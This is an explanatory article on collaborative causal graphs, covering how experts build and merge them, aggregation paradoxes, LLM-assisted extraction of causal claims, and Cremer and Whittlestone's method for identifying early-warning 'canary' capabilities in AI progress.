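# Collaborative causal graphs for mapping how AI development leads to societal outcomes

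## What is a collaborative causal graph?

A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes stand for factors or events, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. A collaborative causal graph is one that several people build together, or one that combines graphs they drew separately. Researchers in fields from management to ecology have used such diagrams since the 1970s, usually calling them "cognitive maps" or "causal maps". In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed using them to find early signs that artificial intelligence (AI) is about to change society on a scale that would be hard to undo.

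Working out how AI development might change a country's politics takes knowledge from several fields. A machine learning researcher may have a good idea of what AI systems will soon be able to do but no idea how a parliament reacts to a scandal. The reverse may be true of a former legislator. In a collaborative causal graph, each can draw arrows for the causes and effects they know about, and both can see where their contributions connect.

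### Nodes, arrows and loops

The example used throughout is only an illustration and is not based on expert input or data. It has five nodes: AI capability (A), serious incidents (I), public concern (C), the industry's political influence (L) and the strictness of regulation (R). Each can rise or fall, and the arrows between them carry signs. A plus sign means that a change in the first factor pushes the second in the same direction, and a minus sign means that it pushes the second in the opposite direction. The signs don't indicate whether a change is good or bad.

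| Arrow | Sign | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| A → I | plus | More capable AI leads to more serious incidents |
| I → C | plus | More incidents lead to more public concern |
| C → R | plus | More public concern leads to stricter regulation |
| A → L | plus | More capable AI gives the industry more political influence |
| L → R | minus | More industry influence leads to looser regulation |
| R → A | minus | Stricter regulation holds AI capability down |

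The minus sign in the last row means that a law leaves AI capability lower than it would otherwise have been, not that existing systems get worse when the law passes. The signs in the other rows are also relative to what would otherwise have happened.

Signs also depend on how people name the nodes. *Causal mapping for evaluators* (Powell, Copestake and Remnant, 2023) uses the example of a claim that a recession led to unemployment, which an analyst could record as a minus arrow from "recession" to "employment". In the example above, renaming R "laxity of regulation" would flip three of the six signs without changing anyone's beliefs. This causes problems when two experts have used opposite names for the same thing.

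A path is a chain of arrows followed from node to node in the direction they point. It is positive if an even number of its arrows (or none) are marked minus, and negative if an odd number are. Two paths lead from AI capability to regulation, a positive one through incidents and public concern and a negative one through industry influence. The signs alone are therefore not enough to tell whether more capable AI brings stricter regulation. One would also have to know how strong the arrows are, and probably how fast they act.

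A feedback loop is a path that returns to its starting node. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop dampens it. *Systems Mapping*, a chapter of an online textbook, classifies loops with the same counting rule used for paths. A loop is reinforcing if it has no minus arrows or an even number of them, and balancing otherwise. The example contains two loops.

- **A → I → C → R → A.** Capability rises, incidents multiply, the public worries, legislators tighten the rules, and the tighter rules hold capability back. There is one minus on the way round, so the loop is balancing.
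- **A → L → R → A.** Capability rises, the industry gains influence and uses it to keep regulation loose, and loose regulation lets capability rise further. There are two minuses, so the loop is reinforcing. (It runs downwards just as well: a setback for AI capability costs the industry influence, regulation tightens, and capability suffers again.)

An acyclic graph is a causal graph with no feedback loops. Both loops in the example pass through the arrow from regulation to capability, so anyone who thinks that regulation has no effect on capability would delete that arrow, making the graph acyclic. Merging acyclic graphs can create loops. Suppose one expert draws the first five arrows and a second expert, who knows only about the effects of regulation, draws the sixth. The merged graph has loops even though each expert's graph is acyclic. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs* ("DAG" is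 short for directed acyclic graph), point out that this happens often, because some experts draw opposing arrows between the same two nodes and others add links that close a longer chain.

### Three readings of an arrow

So far "influences" has been doing a lot of work. An arrow from X to Y can mean at least three different things.

An arrow from X to Y can mean that X is necessary for Y. Graphs of technical progress often use arrows in a sense close to this. Cremer and Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021), the longer version of their proposal, defines an arrow between two AI capabilities as meaning at least that progress on the first allows further progress on the second, and lets researchers use the stricter meaning "necessary" if they choose. The 2020 version was looser, with a positive arrow standing only for a positive causal influence.

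An arrow from X to Y can also mean that X makes Y more likely. This meaning suits events that either happen or don't, such as a legislature passing a law. A scandal makes a new law more likely, though legislatures also pass laws without a scandal.

The remaining reading of an arrow is that more of X means more of Y. All six arrows in the example have this reading, which requires nodes that can increase or decrease.

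These readings can conflict. Electricity is necessary for every AI incident, but nobody would watch the power supply for warning of one. A necessary condition does raise the probability of its effect (from zero), but when the condition is nearly always present, observing it doesn't help predict when the effect will come. A factor can also matter a great deal without being necessary, as the scandal does. And "more means more" can hold over only part of a range. Perhaps somewhat more capable AI systems cause more incidents because people trust them with more, while much more capable ones cause fewer because they make fewer mistakes. The Systems Thinker, a publication on systems methods, discusses this kind of dispute, where a link could be plus or minus depending on where the system is operating. A common remedy is to add nodes. "Reliance on AI" and "error rate" would each get their own path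 to incidents, one positive and one negative. The dispute would then be about which path is stronger, which is the right question, rather than about a single sign.

Two experts working on a joint graph may draw the same arrow but mean different things by it. Most practitioners accept this. According to Powell and colleagues, people express causal claims in an endless variety of ways ("may have been necessary for", "was one factor blocking"), but analysts, with few exceptions, reduce them all to the claim that X somehow influences Y, recording at most whether the influence is positive or negative. They do this because people rarely mention in conversation whether a cause was necessary or how large its effect was, and pressing them for a figure may produce spurious precision. This simplification is reasonable for sorting through thousands of interview statements. It is less justified for early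 warning, where someone has to decide what to watch, and it matters a good deal whether a capability is necessary for everything that follows or is just one more thing that helps.

Three more formal kinds of causal graph avoid the ambiguity by fixing what an arrow means:

- A causal loop diagram has plus and minus signs on its arrows, as in the example, and its purpose is to bring out the feedback loops.
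- A fuzzy cognitive map has a weight on each arrow, usually between −1 and 1, may contain loops, and allows a user to calculate step by step how a change spreads, as Osoba and Kosko describe.
- A Bayesian network is an acyclic graph in which each node has a probability for every combination of its direct causes; Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, in *Seven methods for mapping systems*, note that its nodes tend to have no more than two incoming arrows.

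### Beliefs and data

The graphs in this tradition record what people believe. Powell and colleagues found broadly the same definition across the literature, in which an arrow from C to E means that some person, P, believes that C in some sense causally influences E.

Statisticians use identical-looking diagrams for a different purpose. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to establish them, and Powell and colleagues credit him with challenging a near-total taboo on explicit causal claims in twentieth-century statistics. In his approach, the graph is a researcher's set of assumptions, including the assumption that there is no direct effect wherever an arrow is missing. If the assumptions hold, the researcher can use data to estimate how large the effects are. *Final Words*, the closing chapter of a textbook on causal models in social science, describes the process as forming a model,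 updating it with data and then querying it.

To decide whether public concern leads to regulation, a researcher who follows Pearl's approach would want measurements of both, over many countries or years, and would worry about anything that might affect both, such as a change of government. Someone building a collaborative graph would ask people who have watched regulation being made. Asking people takes less work and can cover things that have not happened yet, which is most of its appeal for AI, but it yields testimony rather than measurements. If nine out of ten experts draw an arrow from concern to regulation, that is good evidence that experts believe in the link and some evidence that it exists. It is not evidence that the link is strong, and Powell and colleagues warn against confusing the strength of the evidence for a link with the strength of the link itself.

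Paths need even more care, because they can combine claims about different situations. Powell and colleagues give the example of two farmers. A pig farmer reports that a compensation grant for pig disease left him with more cash. A wheat farmer reports that having more cash led him to buy more seed. A graph that combines the two statements has a path from pig disease grants to seed purchases, which neither farmer claimed and which is probably false, because the first arrow holds for pig farmers and the second for wheat farmers. The same can happen with AI. One expert may draw an arrow from capability to incidents with hospital software in mind, and another may draw an arrow from incidents to public concern while thinking of election fakes. Together, the arrows form a path from capability to public concern that neither expert claimed.

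An old difficulty in the field is whether to treat such a graph as a picture of what people believe or of how the world works. Powell and colleagues propose treating it instead as a store of evidence that someone must weigh before drawing conclusions about what causes what. This is sensible advice for evaluators, who can re-examine the project in question. The advice is harder for Cremer and Whittlestone to follow, because they want to use the graph to decide which areas of AI progress deserve attention. The experts' beliefs therefore have to be roughly right about the world, and Cremer and Whittlestone accept that only trials of the method can determine how accurate it is.

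### Origins

The American scholar Robert Axelrod brought the approach into political science. *Structure of decision: The cognitive maps of political elites* (Axelrod, 1976) combines methods for mapping the stated beliefs of decision makers with five studies that applied them, on subjects ranging from Gouverneur Morris at the American Constitutional Convention to the politics of controlling the oceans. Axelrod defined a cognitive map in terms of "the causal assertions of a person with respect to a particular policy domain" (quoted in I. N. Gallhofer's review of the book; VVSOR, 2020).

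Coders break a text, such as the minutes of a meeting, into simple assertions, each with a cause, a linking verb and an effect, and mark each link as positive, negative or neutral. For example, the invented sentence "Withdrawing the troops would weaken our influence" becomes a negative arrow from withdrawal to influence. The coders then join the assertions into one graph, with the policy options at one end and what the decision maker values at the other. Adding up the paths from an option to the valued outcome gives the option's total effect, and a decision maker who acts consistently with their stated beliefs should choose an option whose total effect is positive. Gallhofer found the coding reliable, but noted that the book does not fully explain how to combine assertions and that the consistency test is inconclusive when several options have a positive total effect.

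One of the five studies resembles a forecast. Before Syria intervened in Jordan in 1970, experts had drawn a map for a hypothetical crisis. Experts also mapped the real crisis, and the two maps showed what Gallhofer calls a striking correspondence. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case and compares one expert map with another.

Axelrod's maps mostly represented one person or one document at a time, but maps of several people's views soon followed. In 1977, Michel Bougon and colleagues elicited maps from individual members of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra and combined them into an average map of the whole. The management scholar Colin Eden began with open interviews of individual managers, and by 1988 he was building maps directly with groups to help them solve a problem they faced. Powell and colleagues note that in this line of work the process has nearly always mattered at least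 as much as the finished map. They also report Eden's point, which applies to every collaborative graph, that it is ambiguous what a collective map represents. One can plausibly say that a map shows what the group thinks if its members argued their way to a consensus, but it is harder to say whose view it shows if an analyst merged their separate maps afterwards.

Both forms are still in use. Causal Map, a company that makes causal mapping software, lists twenty teams that published work on causal mapping or closely related methods between 2011 and 2026. Some of these teams hold group workshops, while others merge maps or use language models to extract causal claims from documents.

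Cremer and Whittlestone adopted the technique from this management tradition. Their 2021 version draws on Eden for the idea that a group has both shared and conflicting assumptions, and that a joint graph should combine these into a picture more accurate than any one expert's view. Eden's managers didn't need that accuracy, since a map can help a team reach a decision even if it is wrong. But people who rely on a warning system built on a wrong map will watch the wrong things.

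## How do several experts build one graph together?

Most projects follow the same steps. The organisers choose the outcome to explain, the period to cover and the experts, then collect factors and merge any that are the same thing under different names. The experts draw arrows, someone records their reasons and disagreements, and the group analyses and revises the graph. Cremer and Whittlestone deliberately describe their own version loosely, citing Eden for the view that no ready-made design fits every study. The organisers therefore have many choices to make, several of which change the finished graph.

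### From a question to a first draft

A question is easier to graph if it names an outcome and a period. "What will make AI regulation in this country stricter or looser over the next five years?" names both, while "How will AI affect politics?" is too vague to draw. The period can change which arrows belong in the graph. Over six months a new law probably has little effect on AI capability, so the arrow R → A in the five-factor example would disappear, along with both loops, but over ten years it would stay. Two experts with different periods in mind will therefore draw different graphs even if they otherwise agree.

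Factors come from interviews, surveys or workshops. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know from their own work. For example, organisers may want a list of milestones, the capabilities that AI must reach before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is roughly AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive skills that economically relevant tasks require. The organisers can ask machine learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day and turn each limitation into a milestone, since asking for the milestones directly doesn't draw on the researchers' expertise. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest interviews first, because an interviewer can fit the questions to the person, and then a survey of a much larger group to check which milestones most experts accept as important. For a group in one room, the handbook *Visible Thinking*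 (Bryson, Ackermann, Eden and Finn, 2004) describes a paper-only method in which participants write ideas on oval cards, stick them to a wall, and then move and link them.

The resulting list will contain duplicates. "Public concern" and "public worry about AI" are presumably the same factor. "Distrust of AI companies" may be a different one, since a person can distrust the companies without worrying much about AI. Leaving duplicates unmerged breaks paths. If one expert draws an arrow from incidents to "public worry" and another draws one from "public concern" to regulation, the joint graph has no path from incidents to regulation. But merging too many factors hides real distinctions, and merging opposites ("strictness" with "laxity") mixes up the arrows' signs. Whoever does the merging should keep the original wording and ask the experts about doubtful cases.

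The organisers have to say whether they want only direct influences before anyone draws an arrow. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking whether X directly influences Y and asking whether X is upstream of Y by any route. In the five-factor example, AI capability is upstream of regulation but has no direct arrow to it. An expert who answers the upstream question by mistake will add an arrow A → R, and the joint graph will then count the same influence twice, along the longer paths and along the new arrow.

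Five factors allow 20 possible arrows, and thirty factors allow 870. That is too many to ask about one by one, so organisers usually let experts draw the arrows that come to mind. As Lin and colleagues note, people find it easier to list links they know than to rule out all the implausible ones. But a missing arrow is then ambiguous, because the expert may have considered the link and rejected it, or may never have thought about it. A simple remedy is to show each expert the arrows that others drew and ask for a yes, a no or a "don't know". The difference between "no" and "don't know" matters a great deal when the graphs are merged.

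A group benefits from recording who drew each arrow, why, and what setting they had in mind. Later readers can then see, for example, that one arrow is about hospital software and another is about fake election content. The notes also preserve minority views that the group voted down.

The analysis can begin by finding which factors have the most arrows leaving them, which paths lead to the outcome, and where the loops are. Cremer and Whittlestone look for milestones that underpin many others. The organisers then take the results back to the experts, who may find that the merged graph implies something none of them meant.

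### Who takes part

Which arrows appear in the graph depends partly on which experts are chosen. A panel made up only of AI company staff might leave out the arrow from industry influence to looser regulation, and a panel of campaigners might leave out any benefit of AI that reduces public concern. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend deciding in advance which kinds of expertise the question requires. Their panel for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would include cognitive scientists, philosophers, developmental psychologists, evolutionary biologists and specialists in animal cognition alongside computer scientists, because some of them know the order in which mental abilities develop in animals and children. A panel on AI and regulation would need engineers and political scientists instead.

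It is less clear whether people who are affected by AI systems but have no professional expertise should also help draw the graph. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue that they should in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. Their main example is an algorithm that American health-care providers used to select patients with complex needs for extra support programmes. The designers used past spending as a stand-in for need, in effect relying on a causal graph with a single arrow from need to spending. But access to care also affects spending, and African American patients have historically had less access, so they spent less when equally ill. The algorithm therefore tended to underestimate their risk, which kept them out of the programmes.

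Martin and colleagues think African American patients would probably have spotted the missing arrow. That is plausible, but nobody ran the exercise beforehand, and a researcher who studies health inequality might have spotted it too. The example is strong evidence that the designers' graph was too small, but weaker evidence about whom they should have invited.

Their proposed method, community-based system dynamics, goes further than consultation by teaching community members to draw causal loop diagrams and then stock-and-flow models, which simulate quantities that build up or drain over time. The aim is for them to keep using the method without the researchers. Martin (2023), in *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, reports that community groups in Google's project learned the basics and began drawing within two hours. Members of Data 4 Black Lives,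 working with Google and specialists in the method, mapped why medical AI has so little training data from historically marginalised groups. Their diagram included factors that a data engineer might well have missed, such as a "cultural memory of death". It presented trust in medical care as the key lever, because more trust leads to more screening, which produces more data. This account, which is Google's own, shows that people can learn to draw such diagrams quickly, but it does not test whether trust is the key lever or whether the diagram is better than one that specialists would have drawn.

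### Drawing alone and drawing together

Experts can draw separate graphs for an analyst to merge, or they can draw one graph as a group. Either way, one person's views may dominate, early suggestions may anchor everyone else's views, and dissent may get lost.

When experts draw their graphs alone, nobody can talk over anyone else or see another person's arrows before drawing their own. Disagreements are also preserved, at least at first, because each expert has a separate graph. The danger is that the analyst who merges the graphs decides which factors are synonyms and which arrows to keep, which quietly gives control to someone who may know less about the subject than any of the experts. Experts who draw alone also can't discover that they meant different things by the same word.

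A group can discover this because its members ask each other what they mean. It can also notice a link that no member would have drawn alone. But a senior member may win an argument because of their rank, the first arrows drawn influence the rest, and anyone who stays silent will seem to agree. The final consensus map doesn't show who gave way.

A common compromise is to have people work alone first and then talk. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, did this in a Dutch city that keeps a public register of the algorithms it uses. They chose one entry, a rule-based program called Avola that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Eight people took part in the study and six in the mapping: two municipal staff, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. The municipal staff had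 their own workshop, so the other four didn't have to criticise the register in front of the people who run it.

Each participant received a worksheet of 11 questions and a large printed map, which the researchers had drafted mostly from the register. They annotated the map alone for 40 minutes, then exchanged ideas and kept annotating for another 40. The researchers then combined the six annotated maps. The arrows on the combined map mostly show who controls whom and who reports to whom, so it is not strictly a causal graph, but the organisers of a causal graph face the same choices.

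The groups added quite different things. Civil society staff added routes for complaints that the register had left out, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. Municipal staff added the chain of political bodies above the program, from the aldermen who commissioned it up to the national parliament. The ombudsman staff added the least, a few support organisations and counsellors for citizens to turn to, and mostly used the map to prompt questions. Each group had only two people, so some of these differences may be personal, but a map from any one group would have left out a lot. The researchers used the combined map for a safety analysis and found hazards that they say they would not have found from the register alone, such as caseworkers approving mistaken recommendations because they trust the program too much.

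Working alone first kept the participants from influencing one another, but the researchers' draft could still influence them, since all six had it from the start. Vennix (1996) notes in *Group Model Building* that a preliminary model saves time, but participants may not regard the result as theirs. The ombudsman staff also doubted the approach itself. One of them called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the citizen's experience. Participants could add boxes and arrows to the map, but they could not turn it into another kind of account. Nobody took part as a benefit applicant, so the ombudsman and the civil society organisations represented applicants.

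### Rules for merging

An analyst who has several separate graphs with the same factors needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is to keep every arrow that anybody drew. This suits an early stage, when the aim is to avoid missing anything, but one careless expert can add arrows that nobody else believes in. Keeping only the arrows that a majority drew removes these, but it also removes any arrow that only one specialist knew about, and that knowledge may be why the specialist was invited.

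If the experts put weights on their arrows, as in a fuzzy cognitive map, the analyst can average them, but the average can mislead when experts disagree about an arrow's sign or leave the arrow out. Suppose one expert gives the arrow from industry influence to strictness of regulation a weight of −0.8, and another gives it +0.8, believing that large companies lobby for strict rules to keep out small rivals. The average is zero, meaning "no influence", which neither expert believes. Or suppose one expert gives an arrow 0.9 and two leave it out. The average is 0.9 if the analyst ignores the blanks and 0.3 if the analyst counts them as zeros. The right choice depends on whether the two experts rejected the link or had no opinion.

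*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) gives an example in which majority voting works well. An aid agency asks three experts about the causes of famine. All three think that rainfall affects crop yields and that crop yields affect famine. They disagree about political conflict. Expert 1 thinks it causes famine directly, Expert 2 thinks it acts only by reducing crop yields, and Expert 3 thinks it does both. Each of the two disputed arrows gets two votes out of three, so the majority graph contains both and matches Expert 3's.

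Now take three experts on AI and three of the factors in the running example:

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability → concern | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Concern → regulation | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
| Regulation → capability | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |

Each of the three experts has drawn a chain of two arrows, so all three graphs are acyclic. Each arrow appears in two of the three graphs, so a majority vote keeps all three arrows, and together they form a loop that no expert drew. Keeping every arrow that any expert drew gives the same loop, and keeping only the arrows that all the experts drew leaves none.

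This matters most when the merged graph has to be acyclic, as a Bayesian network does. Bradley and colleagues work in that setting, and they prove that majority voting is not the only rule with the problem. With three or more factors, no merging rule can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The rule works for any combination of acyclic graphs that the experts might submit.
2. The merged graph is always acyclic.
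3. Whether the merged graph contains an arrow depends only on which experts drew that arrow, and the rule doesn't favour including it over leaving it out, or the reverse. Bradley and colleagues call this unbiasedness.
4. No single expert decides the whole graph regardless of what the others think.

A group of experts is decisive for an arrow if the merged graph contains the arrow when they, and nobody else, draw it. Since the rule treats drawing an arrow and omitting it alike, whenever the experts split into two camps over an arrow, exactly one camp is decisive for it. If we pick one decisive group for each of the loop's three arrows, the three groups must have at least one member in common. Otherwise, every expert could omit at least one of the three arrows, so every expert's graph could be acyclic while the merged graph contained the full loop.

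It follows that if one group is decisive for the first arrow and another for the second, the overlap between them is decisive for the third. If it weren't, everyone outside the overlap would be decisive for the third arrow, and the three groups would have no common member. Overlaps of overlaps are also decisive, and they shrink until they contain one person, so the rule copies that person's graph.

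Giving up any one of the four conditions removes the contradiction, so there are several ways out.

The easiest option is to allow loops, which causal loop diagrams and fuzzy cognitive maps can contain. The loop in the table looks believable, since it is a shorter version of the balancing loop in the five-factor example. Whether it is a discovery or a mistake depends on why the experts left out the other arrows. If each had no opinion on the missing arrow, the loop combines three pieces of partial knowledge, which is the purpose of a collaborative graph. But if each considered the missing arrow and rejected it, the merged graph contradicts all three experts.

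Another option is to let the experts draw arrows only from earlier factors to later ones, so that merging their arrows can't create a loop. They must first agree on the order, for instance by giving each factor a date. Regulation in 2027 could then affect capability in 2028 but not capability in 2026.

The rule can also require more than a simple majority, which favours "no" over "yes". With k factors, the combined graph cannot contain a loop if each arrow needs support from more than (k − 1)/k of the experts. Suppose every arrow in a loop had that much support. Fewer than 1/k of the experts would have omitted any given arrow, and the loop has at most k arrows, so at least one expert would have drawn the whole loop. That is impossible because each expert's graph is acyclic. For three factors the threshold is more than two thirds, so the arrows in the table, at exactly two thirds, do not meet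 it. For five factors it is more than four fifths, so with 20 experts an arrow needs 17 votes. Few disputed arrows would get that many, and the rule approaches unanimity as the number of factors grows.

An analyst could instead add arrows from most to least supported, skipping any arrow that would close a loop. This keeps more of the graph, but in the example all three arrows have equal support, so whoever breaks the tie decides which arrow is dropped.

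Letting a specialist decide each arrow is a good way to get better arrows, but it doesn't ensure that the graph is acyclic. The engineer might approve the arrow from capability to concern, the political scientist the one from concern to regulation, and the economist the one from regulation to capability, which would bring back the loop.

Bradley and colleagues reject the option of averaging the experts' probabilities instead of merging their graphs, because averaging can destroy causal knowledge that all the experts share. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.8, so the probability of both is 0.64. The other gives each 0.2, so the probability of both is 0.04. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both, but if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The averaged figures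 therefore imply that drought and instability tend to occur together, which both experts deny. With equal weights, averaging fails to preserve independence whenever the two experts disagree about both probabilities, and unequal weights don't help in general unless one expert has all the weight. Geometric averaging, the best-known alternative, does not always preserve independence either.

The statisticians Christian Genest and Carl Wagner, who proved this in 1984, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a merging rule to preserve independence. Bradley and colleagues disagree, because they think merging the probabilities should not override a causal judgement that all the experts share. They propose merging the arrows first and then the probabilities, which must fit the agreed graph. This order also seems better for political questions, where experts may agree on what influences what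 but disagree widely on the numbers. However, the analyst then has to deal with the impossibility result before reaching any probabilities.

### Larger crowds and machine coding

Workshops involve a handful of people at a time. Lin and colleagues want to ask many more, each about a small part of the graph, and to include simulated experts such as language models. They cite a network of 394 nodes that Daniel Berenberg and James Bagrow built in 2018 from the judgements of roughly 100 people. Their paper is a position paper supported by two small studies.

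Lin and colleagues mainly argue that contributors differ, and that a merging method should estimate how. One person may know one corner of the graph perfectly and nothing else. Another may know a little about everything but sometimes reverse an arrow. Others may be right but unsure, or may be lying. Lin and colleagues think that pooling the answers to each question directly makes better use of fragmentary knowledge than inferring a graph for each person and merging the graphs. They would use the pattern of answers to estimate both how hard each question was and how reliable each person is. This takes more computation but doesn't force a person who knows three arrows to supply a whole graph.

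For their study with people, Lin and colleagues used Asia, a standard teaching example of a Bayesian network, which has eight nodes and eight arrows and is about lung disease. Twenty participants read descriptions of the variables and judged pairs of them. Some gave extreme scores to almost every pair while others spread their scores out, and participants agreed on some pairs but not on others. This variation supports Lin and colleagues' claim that contributors are not interchangeable. They don't report whether the pooled answers recovered the Asia network.

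The other study, by Lin and colleagues, simulated five experts, one good, three moderate and one poor, who compared pairs of variables in a medical network of 37 nodes and a random network of 100. Simply averaging their answers gave a rough version of the true causal order, though more slowly for the larger network. On the 37-node network, giving the more accurate experts more weight gave a clearer order. These results are encouraging for both ways of combining answers, but the simulated experts made only the errors that the researchers had programmed. Real experts read the same papers and share misconceptions, and averaging more of them doesn't cancel an error that they all make. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest consistency checks and outside sources, though they describe such controls as far from mature.

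A causal order places every factor either upstream or downstream of another, so it cannot represent a loop. This further limit applies particularly to political questions. In the five-factor example, capability and regulation are each upstream of the other, so an expert asked which comes first has no correct answer to give.

Language models can also help by interviewing people and extracting arrows from what they say. Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan (2025) automated most of this process in *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale*. An AI interviewer asked online workers about important problems facing the United States and their causes, adapting its questions to their answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 then read each transcript and listed every causal claim as a cause and an effect, with a verbatim quotation. To guard against invented evidence, the software rejected any claim whose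 quotation did not match the transcript. Because the model made up its own labels for causes and effects, the researchers then grouped labels with similar meanings, using numerical representations of those meanings and some manual correction.

Powell and colleagues collected 163 interviews in the autumn of 2023. The language model cost about 60 dollars to use, and the researchers spent around 13 hours setting up, testing and checking. By their count, the transcripts contained 1,154 causal links, and the model listed 1,024. One researcher scored the listed links for accuracy and found 65 per cent fully correct, which is about 670 links, or fewer than three in five of those in the transcripts. The errors seemed mostly random, though they were more common where human analysts also found the text hard to code. The researchers consider this good enough for a sketch of how people see a subject,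 but not for high-stakes evaluations unless someone corrects the coding by hand.

Grouping labels also loses information. A summary map with 11 factors covered 42 per cent of the claims and put "military strengthening" and "military weakening" into the same factor, "International conflict", because opposites are close in meaning by the software's measure. This may not matter for a list of themes, but it would ruin a causal loop diagram, which depends on whether each link is positive or negative.

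The participants were not experts, and they were talking about the present. The coding instructions for the model excluded hypothetical connections, such as "if we had X we would get Z". Much of what an expert would say about future AI and politics takes that form, so anyone using the method for early warning would have to rewrite that instruction and measure the accuracy again.

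## How have graphs been used to find early warning signs in AI?

Cremer and Whittlestone found little in earlier research to help them decide which areas of AI progress to watch. Surveys had asked experts when a distant event such as HLMI would arrive, and the experts disagreed widely. Other projects, such as the annual AI Index, tracked current progress on many measures without systematically trying to work out which mattered most. Cremer and Whittlestone tried to link current progress to distant events by looking for capabilities that researchers are working on now and that would enable many later ones. They call these capabilities canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

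Using graphs to find early warning signs assumes that capabilities arrive in sequence and that a few of them matter far more than the rest. Cremer and Whittlestone give two examples of such pivotal capabilities. Musical protolanguage, a song-like forerunner of speech, may have made grammar possible in humans, and training many-layered neural networks arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Both were identified in hindsight, and identifying such a capability in advance is harder.

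In 2009, thirteen specialists in human-level AI met to agree on a roadmap towards it. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that the participants tended to argue for paths that fitted their own research, and that they never produced the roadmap. Instead, they produced seven scenarios, ranging from learning to play video games to doing ordinary human jobs, and placed them on a grid based on theories of child development, with no arrows between them. By 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that progress in AI had called more than half of this map into question. They proposed trying again with causal maps or fuzzy cognitive maps, because one graph can show several competing paths.

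### The three steps

The organisers first choose an event to watch for. The method then has three steps:

1. Experts name the milestones on the way to the event, usually by describing what current AI can't do.
2. Experts draw arrows between the milestones to show which depend on which.
3. The group picks out the milestones that open the way to many others, or that control access to an important one. These are the canaries.

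For the second step, Cremer and Whittlestone suggested in 2020 that the experts get brief training and then split into groups, each with as wide a mix of expertise as possible. Each group draws a graph. The organisers look for what the graphs have in common, and the experts discuss the remaining disagreements with a mediator and vote on the final graph.

A majority vote can create a loop that no expert drew, as described in the previous section. This would be especially problematic here if the arrows mean that one milestone is necessary for another, because no milestone in the loop could come first.

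### Two tests for a canary

The 2021 version gives two tests. A milestone passes the first if it has many outgoing arrows, and the experts and organisers decide how many count as "many". It passes the second if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every path to at least one important later milestone goes through it.

The tests can pick different milestones. Here is an invented graph for a social media bot that can change how people vote:

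- Memory of past chats → consistent persona
- Memory of past chats → personal appeals
- Memory of past chats → sustained argument
- Consistent persona → natural conversation
- Personal appeals → natural conversation
- Sustained argument → natural conversation
- Slang and humour → natural conversation
- Natural conversation → changed votes

Memory has three outgoing arrows and every other milestone has one, so memory passes the first test. It isn't a bottleneck, because the path from slang and humour bypasses it. Natural conversation is a bottleneck, since every path to changed votes goes through it, but it has only one outgoing arrow.

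Memory is the earlier of the two canaries, three arrows before changed votes, but bots might gain memory and still be poor at conversation for years. Natural conversation is only one arrow before changed votes, so it gives less notice but is a more reliable sign.

The second test can single out bottlenecks only if the arrows mean "helps", so that a bot can reach natural conversation by any of the four routes. If they mean "is necessary for", natural conversation requires all four of the milestones that point to it. Three of those require memory, so memory is necessary too. The same is true of every other milestone in the graph, so the test selects all of them.

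The first test also has a weakness, because it counts only direct arrows. If a ninth arrow led from "cheap data storage" to memory, storage would score one, even though it would indirectly enable everything that memory enables.

### From the workshop to the journal

Cremer and Whittlestone presented the first version at a workshop on evaluating AI progress, where their paper won the best paper award. The journal version followed in February 2021, and a 2024 collection, *An Anthology of Global Risk*, reprinted it. The method changed in several ways between the two versions:

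| | Workshop version (2020) | Journal version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of graph | Recommends fuzzy cognitive maps | Any causal graph, with or without numbers |
| Who draws it | Mixed groups draw separate graphs for merging | Individuals draw first and then agree on a shared graph, or the whole group draws one |
| Test for a canary | Many outgoing arrows | Many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck |
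| Illustrations | HLMI | HLMI and election manipulation |
| Canaries for HLMI | Two | Three |
| Use of canaries | Monitoring, forecasting, research and policy preparation | The same, plus public deliberation |

In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone liked fuzzy cognitive maps because a graph could begin as a plain diagram and later become a simulation. But they left the weights blank in their own graph because the experts had described the limitations of AI in very general terms. By 2021 they neither favoured nor excluded numbers, which they thought might give a false sense of certainty about very broad questions but could help in narrower areas with more evidence. This seems right. It is hard to say what a weight of 0.7 on an arrow from "concept formation" to "causal reasoning" would mean, or how anyone could tell if it was wrong.

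Both versions suggest keeping a database of new research on each canary and using prediction platforms to forecast progress. The larger change in the journal version is the addition of participatory technology assessment, in which citizens examine a technology and its likely effects, such as in a citizens' jury. Citizens would use the canaries to decide what to discuss while they could still influence it. Cremer and Whittlestone point to Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as a sign that this can work. They also distinguish real participation from consultations that merely help legitimise a technology somebody has already decided on.

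In this plan, experts draw the graph and citizens join afterwards. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the method gives no guidance on which event to worry about, and suggest that people affected by AI could help choose it.

### High-level machine intelligence

The milestones for HLMI came from interviews that Cremer held with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Fourteen worked in machine learning or in computer science with a specialism in AI. By Cremer and Whittlestone's count, the other eleven were three philosophers, two mathematicians, two cognitive psychologists, and one expert each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The 25 came from universities and companies and were at different career stages.

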